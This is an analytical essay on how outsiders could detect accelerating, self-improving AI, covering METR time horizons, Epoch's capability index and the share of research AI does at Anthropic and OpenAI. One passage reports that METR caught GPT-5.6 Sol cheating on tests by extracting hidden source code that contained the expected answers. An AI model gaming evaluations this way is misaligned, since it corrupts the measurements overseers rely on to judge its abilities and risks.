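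Outsiders still get few independent accounts of companies' work on self-improving AI. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, published in *TIME* in October 2026, Perrigo (2026) described a new report as a "rare look" at how companies that warn about self-improving AI are trying to build it.

If a leading company stopped releasing models altogether, people would notice. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named a decision to keep models internal as a milestone to watch for. But outsiders would get no such warning if the company kept its best models internal and sold weaker versions that steadily improved.

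## What capability tests can no longer measure

Even when outsiders can try a company's best model, their tests may be too easy for it. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them, but scores become misleading well before that. Suppose the chance of answering a typical question rises with a model's ability along an S-shaped curve, and ability increases by the same amount with each new model. Starting from 50%, the next four models would score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, with gains shrinking from 23 points to 3. If each increase in ability were instead twice as large as the one before, the scores would be 50%, 73%, 95% and 99.9%, so the gains would still shrink even though progress was accelerating.

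Even a model that knew every answer might score below 100%, because correct answers to faulty questions can be marked wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of academic and professional knowledge, contain errors.

Researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one. Even if each test saturates sooner than the last, progress may not be accelerating. If one test lasts three years and its successor lasts one, progress may have become three times as fast, or the second test may have required only a third as much improvement. Telling these apart requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI.

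A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, less than the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Whether models have saturated the test depends on the setup.

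The rise took eight months, but a score under 1% shows as little about a model's ability as one near 100%. The March models may have been far from solving the environments, or they may have lacked one skill that most of the environments need. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, frontier models also started near zero, scoring under 5% at its release in 2025, and Astra now scores 95.8%. Nobody can tell which of the two rises required the larger improvement in ability.

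### How METR measures time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR tried to get round this problem by introducing a single scale for every task, the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

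p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

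A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model's chance of success can vary from one two-hour task to another instead of being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

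Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, with a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of this apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

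The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration as models crossed this range. The best models crossed it between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour. Part of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore be an artefact of the uneven scale.

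Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the apparent speedup. The next increase in time horizon, from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, took about a year, so the horizon doubled about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, the doubling time was about five months.

### Where the scale runs out

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and called this "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks." METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

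An interval that wide can hide a takeoff. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, a model four months newer should reach about 10 hours, or about 19 hours at twice that pace. Both figures lie inside the interval for Mythos, so METR's measurement could not show whether progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic's index showed a jump at Mythos, which METR's measurement could not confirm or rule out.

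The interval is so wide because few of the tasks still test such a model. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts on 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these results reveal almost nothing new about the model.

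Those short tasks can even distort the result. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and with no very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a bigger effect, cutting the horizon to just over seven hours.

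The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest probably have times that are too high, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%.

These errors matter less for spotting acceleration than for judging the level of ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler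 did not have the data to test this.

### What else distorts a score

A model may have seen a test's answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence of this from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Models given only a bug's description find the right file far more often in the projects SWE-bench uses than in others, which suggests that they have memorised parts of those projects.

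Models also cheat on capability tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as successes rewards cheating, but if they count as failures, the result may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

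Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons directly. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Tests with clear answers could therefore suggest a takeoff when messy research work has sped up much less.

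### When companies' own tests saturate

AI companies test whether their models can do AI research, partly to decide what safeguards they need. These tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic reported in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, that all its tests of this kind were close to saturation.

RE-Bench, a collection of research engineering tasks, shows how fast this can happen. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

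A test of this kind is reassuring only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the company knows the model can do at least that much but not how much more, so it has to look for other evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

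### Making a harder test

Scoring a model takes time even when the test already exists. After getting access to a model, METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to set it up, run about a thousand attempts and check for cheating. METR published its estimate for Mythos on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model. It had no figures then for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, because it lacks the capacity to test every model.

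Building new tasks is slow. METR's larger set came out ten months after the original and had 17 more long tasks. Timing three people on each of 50 sixteen-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one person working full-time, and some attempts would fail. The tasks also go out of date quickly. If horizons double every four months, a test that lasts a year needs tasks eight times as long as the best model's current horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that means tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

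Adding long tasks helped only briefly. In January, the larger set brought the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval down from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Three weeks later, METR published its result for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that that model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its top was more than five times the estimate.

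Another option is to use the 80% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 fell where METR still had plenty of tasks. Commenters on the essay *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was close to the trend by this measure, even though its 50% horizon had jumped. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the jump. But if models keep improving, the 80% horizon will also reach lengths where METR has few tasks, and a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks and be more sensitive to broken tasks.

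Some tasks have no pass mark. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tasks was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A better model can always achieve a faster time, at least until it nears the limits of the hardware. Such a task can therefore still separate stronger models from weaker ones, but it is hard to say how much better a model must be to take off another second.

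METR's latest update, from 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

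That leaves models plenty of room to improve, but experts have to grade the work by hand, and their grades are coarse. Over the past year, the best models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Two grades a year apart are too few to tell whether the improvement sped up.

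## How long it takes to see a trend speed up

One test rarely lasts long enough to show a change of pace. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI notes, so a longer record has to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, base on a single equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

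C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise around that point. It is high if the questions are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to hard.

C, D and α are not known beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model is then 2 units above the old test and 1 unit below the new one, so the new test is 3 units harder. Once researchers have estimated this gap from models that took both tests, they can compare an early model that took only the old test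 with a later one that took only the new test.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and the public index fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the rise of the best models' scores in nearly straight lines is a real finding.

The scale is least reliable at the top. Most models do badly on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The first models to do well on them may therefore score too high. A single score also can't show differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If progress sped up only in software engineering, the overall index would show a weaker acceleration.

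### Looking for a bend

Ho and colleagues test for a change of pace by taking mainly the models that set a record on release and fitting two straight lines that meet at a date called the breakpoint. They use the breakpoint and slopes that give the smallest errors. If the later slope is at least a chosen multiple of the earlier one, they count the change as an acceleration.

The method was tested on simulated data, where the right answer was known. In a typical setup, 600 models were released over ten years, each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the pace of improvement jumped at a set date. When noise was moderate and the jump affected every model, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months.

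Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner than a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the pace has doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

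False alarms are common partly because the slope after a recent bend has to be estimated from only a few models. If two models come out three months apart and chance shifts each score by 1.2 points, the slope between them will typically be wrong by about 7 points a year, which is half the recent trend.

### The speed-up of 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. On the public scale, Epoch AI puts the increase at from about 8 points a year to 15. Because 1.95 is just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used, the change would not count as a speedup under a strict reading of their rule.

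The date of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. The fitted breakpoint is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, and the best predictions on the three measures that sped up came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend, so the early breakpoint may not mean that progress was already accelerating without them.

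A fit made of two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so it puts the bend too early. In Epoch AI's September 2026 version of the two trends, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other line rises 6. The lines are 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024 and, extended backwards, cross in February 2024. One would therefore expect a breakpoint in April even if nothing changed until September.

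With hindsight, evidence of the speed-up came within about three months of o1-mini's release. The model was then 4 points above the old trend but still inside the 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain nine out of ten new record-setting models. The full o1 model followed on 17 December 2024 and scored 142.7, well above the interval's upper limit of 139.2.

People took longer to recognise the change. METR identified a possible speed-up in time horizons in 2025, Ho and colleagues published their breakpoint late that year, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves appeared 19 months after the first reasoning models. Recognition took longer partly because nobody had yet built the index, so a similar change today should take less time to find.

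The acceleration might not appear on every measure, though. A single straight line was the best fit for Epoch AI's fourth measure, which is based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

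### How many months a doubling takes

At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 1.2 points a month. If the pace doubles, the gap between new models and the old trend grows by about 1.2 points each month. Suppose individual releases scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model would then land at least 6 points, or two standard deviations, above the trend by chance about once in forty releases. The gap takes about five months to reach 6 points.

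Outsiders also have to wait for the release. If a company uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, outsiders see a clear signal nine months after the pace doubles. By then the company has made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect.

| True pace | Extra points per month | Months until 6 points clear | With a four-month release delay |
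|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 0.35 | 17 | 21 |
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 times | 1.17 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 times | 2.33 | 3 | 7 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed scatter. The 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 typically fell within about 1.2 points of the trend line. With that much scatter, a doubling would stand out in two months, which agrees with the simulations. But the line was fitted to those same models, so 1.2 points understates the uncertainty in forecasting a new model, which also includes errors in its score and in the line. Epoch AI's 90% interval for mid-November 2026 is 9.6 points wide, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.9, so 3 points is a reasonable scatter to assume when judging a single new release.

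The size of the acceleration matters a great deal in this calculation, unlike in the simulations. The difference may arise because the simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace, so models that improved very fast soon became too good for the tests to measure. Real test-makers could have the same problem.

New records also arrive irregularly. From September 2024 to June 2026, one came every seven or eight weeks on average. But after Claude Fable 5's record on 9 June 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data set a new one before the analysis closed on 1 September. If progress had sped up in June, there would have been no sign of it in the series of records all summer.

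### Several curves through the same points

Finding that a trend sped up in the past doesn't show how it will continue. In Epoch AI's comparison, several upward-bending curves predicted the next six months about as well as the pair of straight lines did, so the comparison could not establish a precise growth rate.

The ECI has risen roughly in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. An upward bend would mean the horizon was growing faster than exponentially.

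An S-curve also starts out looking exponential. The percentage by which it falls short of that exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so the shortfall is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half. With confidence intervals as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a single measurement could easily miss a 50% shortfall.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that a plateau fitted the data about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was written.

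They also proposed a model in which the time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that such a product can grow roughly exponentially while one technology after another takes off, and that it levels off after the last one matures. In their fit, the base-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

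The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in the time horizon itself, so the newest models, with the longest horizons, had by far the most influence on the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same whether the horizon is four minutes or two hours.

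Later results soon contradicted the simple S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours, or about seven after adjusting for METR's newer tasks. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview was above the adjusted ceiling.

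The two-part model is harder to check because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, before the forecast was due to flatten. The ECI offers an indirect test, and it kept rising through the autumn. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough had arrived, since they predicted a plateau only without one. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they were right about that, because the data available in February could not rule out either curve.

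### The records of 2026

Mythos had already set off one alarm in the spring. Todd warned that a single model above the trend should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. The company might also have used unusually large amounts of training compute, which would bring forward gains it could not keep repeating. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend on the ECI.

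The year's records beat Epoch AI's trend only slightly, as the table shows. Epoch fitted the trend to models released up to June and extended it to the end of the year.

| Model | Date | Score | Trend | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 157.1 | 154.4–161.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4–162.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
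| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By 23 October | 169 | 167.2 | 163.8–173.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |

The October scores reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* were still comfortably inside the interval. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter reported the model's record score of 174. That is 6 points, or about five months, ahead of the trend and right at the upper edge of the interval.

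If the old trend had continued, about one new record in twenty would score this high. At the recent rate of records, that would happen by chance roughly once every three years. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a second company, OpenAI, had roughly tied Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. The second result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but a fault in the benchmarks could have raised both scores.

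The record rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, a rate of nearly 28 points a year, or about twice the earlier pace. But the estimate rests on two models, and the second attracted attention because its score was so high. If 3 points of that score were luck, the pace was about 20 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier one.

Epoch AI also revises its scores. Lee reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but by 23 October they had risen to 169 and 166. If the whole upper end of the scale shifted, a score of 174 in November is equivalent to 171 or 172 on the scale used for the September trend, and falls inside the interval. If the scores changed only because Epoch AI added test results for those two models, the 174 can still be compared directly with the September trend.

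The high scores also don't fully carry over to ordinary work. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

The public record therefore suggests a faster trend but doesn't establish one. Outsiders also can't yet tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump, which made up part of the gain in 2024. If the pace has doubled for good, the record should reach about 188 by early May 2027. If November brought a jump and progress has since returned to 14 points a year, it should be about 181. The 7-point difference is slightly more than two standard deviations, so outsiders will probably need about six months of further releases to tell which happened.

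## The share of AI research done by AI

A company can see AI take over parts of its research months before the resulting models reach the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on this, usually the share of a particular kind of work that AI does. The share depends heavily on what they count, as the main figures for 2026 show.

| Month | Company | What the figure counts | AI's share |
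|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | Lines of code merged into production software | Over 80% |
| August | OpenAI | Hours that people and AI agents spend on research | About 76% |
| August | Anthropic | Research and development in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% |
| August | Anthropic | Research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| August | Anthropic | Research and development that Claude does autonomously | None |
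| September | Anthropic | Code contributions | Over 90% |

### Lines of code

The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which puts Claude's share in the low single digits before the company's coding agent, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The September figure comes from a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If the filing also used a broader count, the share may hardly have risen over the summer.

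In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had already warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

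If code per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is four and a half times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are not typing that much. Anthropic gives two likely explanations in a footnote to its May figure: some of the remainder is auto-generated, and the company's tracking doesn't credit Claude with everything it writes. If engineers typed as much as they did in 2024, their part would be only about 2% of the total. A future rise in Claude's reported share from 90% to 98% might therefore reflect only better tracking.

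Much of the new code may also be worth little. One guess, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code".

### Tasks

To work out what share of tasks AI does, a company first needs a list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations, but its task descriptions are too broad. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

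Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of over sixty tasks for AI research alone, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

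Anthropic adopted this scale three months later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

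Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts the share that Claude led at 1% in March. Steady progress could produce even a rise as sharp as that from 1% to 26% in five months. Suppose the degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount every five months. If 1% of tasks start above the line for "leads" and 26% are above it five months later, then 85% will be above it after ten months and 99.7% after fifteen. The share would rise sharply and then level off without any acceleration in the underlying progress.

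Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that crossing this line matters because AI then makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Deciding whether Claude has crossed it on a given task requires judgement, and Claude is rating its own contribution, so any bias in its ratings would directly affect the 26% figure. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

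OpenAI also used Epoch AI's categories, but it classified the text its coding agents produced. It found that agents produced more text in every category in August than in January, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Because OpenAI counted text and Anthropic counted tasks, these results don't show which company has automated more.

The list may also go out of date. Epoch AI points out that an automated laboratory might not need some of today's tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

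### Hours and projects

The 76% for OpenAI follows from its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work. An agent that spends all night on a failed idea adds eight hours to the total. Over the six months to July, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

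Less formal evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents are taking over work from people. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

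Whole projects are harder to count. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, after receiving a fairly vague prompt. That shows AI can lead such a project, but to work out AI's share, we would need to know how many similar attempts failed and how many projects people led in the same period.

AI also changes which work gets done. For this reason, a commenter on the Redwood Research blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done it. If AI did a job like that in one year for a team of ten people, its share of the team's work would go from zero to 29% (4 of 14 person-years), although the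 people would still do everything they did before. *Four views of AI automation* makes a similar point about training models on new tasks, which can involve activities that people never did.

### Decisions

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in judgement, such as knowing which problems matter and which results to trust. To see whether Claude was catching up, the company looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed various models the work up to the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better.

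Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of 129 such cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did in 64%. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the 13-point rise is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce.

Anthropic also chose these cases because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were weak, a researcher who always followed Mythos Preview would improve on their own choice about 24% of the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but these results don't justify letting it choose the direction of research.

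Reports can easily confuse AI's share of decisions with its share of work. Anthropic described setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work, done by people. The Decoder instead wrote that, according to Anthropic, people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

### Why a high share can mean a modest speed-up

Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours carrying out a project and 4 hours choosing its direction and judging the results. If AI takes over the first part and it no longer takes any time, output can rise at most tenfold, because each project still needs 4 of the original 40 hours. Fairly ordinary complications make the gain much smaller.

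| Situation | Human hours per project | Usable hours per week | Projects per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| AI does 90% of the work | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| AI does 90%, but each project needs 12 hours of checking | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| AI does 90%, but the researcher can redirect only a tenth of the freed time | 4 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| AI writes 90% of the code, and coding was half the work | 22 | 40 | 1.8 |

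Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Time saved on coding can be hard to redirect, because a good programmer may not be good at choosing research directions or because new experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic also says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Coding is only part of the work, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that if the rest is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit.

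Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into production, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

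By the same arithmetic, the speed-up can grow suddenly as AI's share of the work approaches 100%. If people can redirect all their freed time, raising the share from 80% to 90% doubles output, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. When the share is high, a small error in measuring it therefore causes a large error in the estimated speed-up.

### Research without a person in charge

Controlled tests give a better idea of what AI can do when nobody steers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and had the paper's authors grade the result. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

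The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of their papers. A repeat with a different model and different supporting software ended in the same kinds of failure. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are a very small sample, and a researcher who has spent months on a question may judge other approaches to it harshly.

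In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed and tested their own ideas for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

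A clear score evidently helps agents, since they can try many variations and keep whatever works, but it may not be enough when the task calls for a new idea. In a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access worked step by step towards a better score. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that succeeded all resembled published ones.

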